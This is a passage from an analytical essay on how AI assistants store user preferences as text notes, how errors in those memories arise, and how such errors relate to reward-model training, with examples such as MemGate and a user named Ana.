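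These assistants store preferences as text, and most of the experiments don't change the trained model or its reward. Errors in writing and retrieving notes are therefore evidence about memory systems, not direct evidence about what a reward model would learn from the same requests.

The application errors are more relevant because the trained model receives the context but misjudges whether it matters. A reward model that takes context as an input faces the same problem. None of these benchmarks varied the reward used in training, so we can't tell from them whether it contributed to the errors. People who compare answers might favour ones that mention their interests, which would teach a model to mention them more often, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

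MemGate comes closest to a learned reward. It learned which notes to admit from 1,640 comparisons, each between a note that suited a question and one that didn't. GPT-4o-mini helped build those comparisons, so the filter learned from a language model's judgments about when a preference applies. C3PO, the method for training on feedback with a limited scope, relied on GPT-4 in a similar way.

Conditional preferences are in some respects easier to store as text than as comparison data. A note can include "only tonight" or "only if she still feels like it", and the user can read, correct or delete it. The usual comparison record has no field for such conditions. Lee and colleagues' assistant does not treat a selection alone as evidence of a preference, whereas a standard reward model learns almost entirely from selections.

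Mistakes in an assistant's memory can also affect a reward model trained later. Suppose the note about Tuesdays leads Ana's assistant to offer her two kinds of pizza, and she picks the cheaper one. If a developer trains on that choice, the data would show which pizza she preferred but not whether she wanted pizza. Deleting the note would not remove her choice from the training data.
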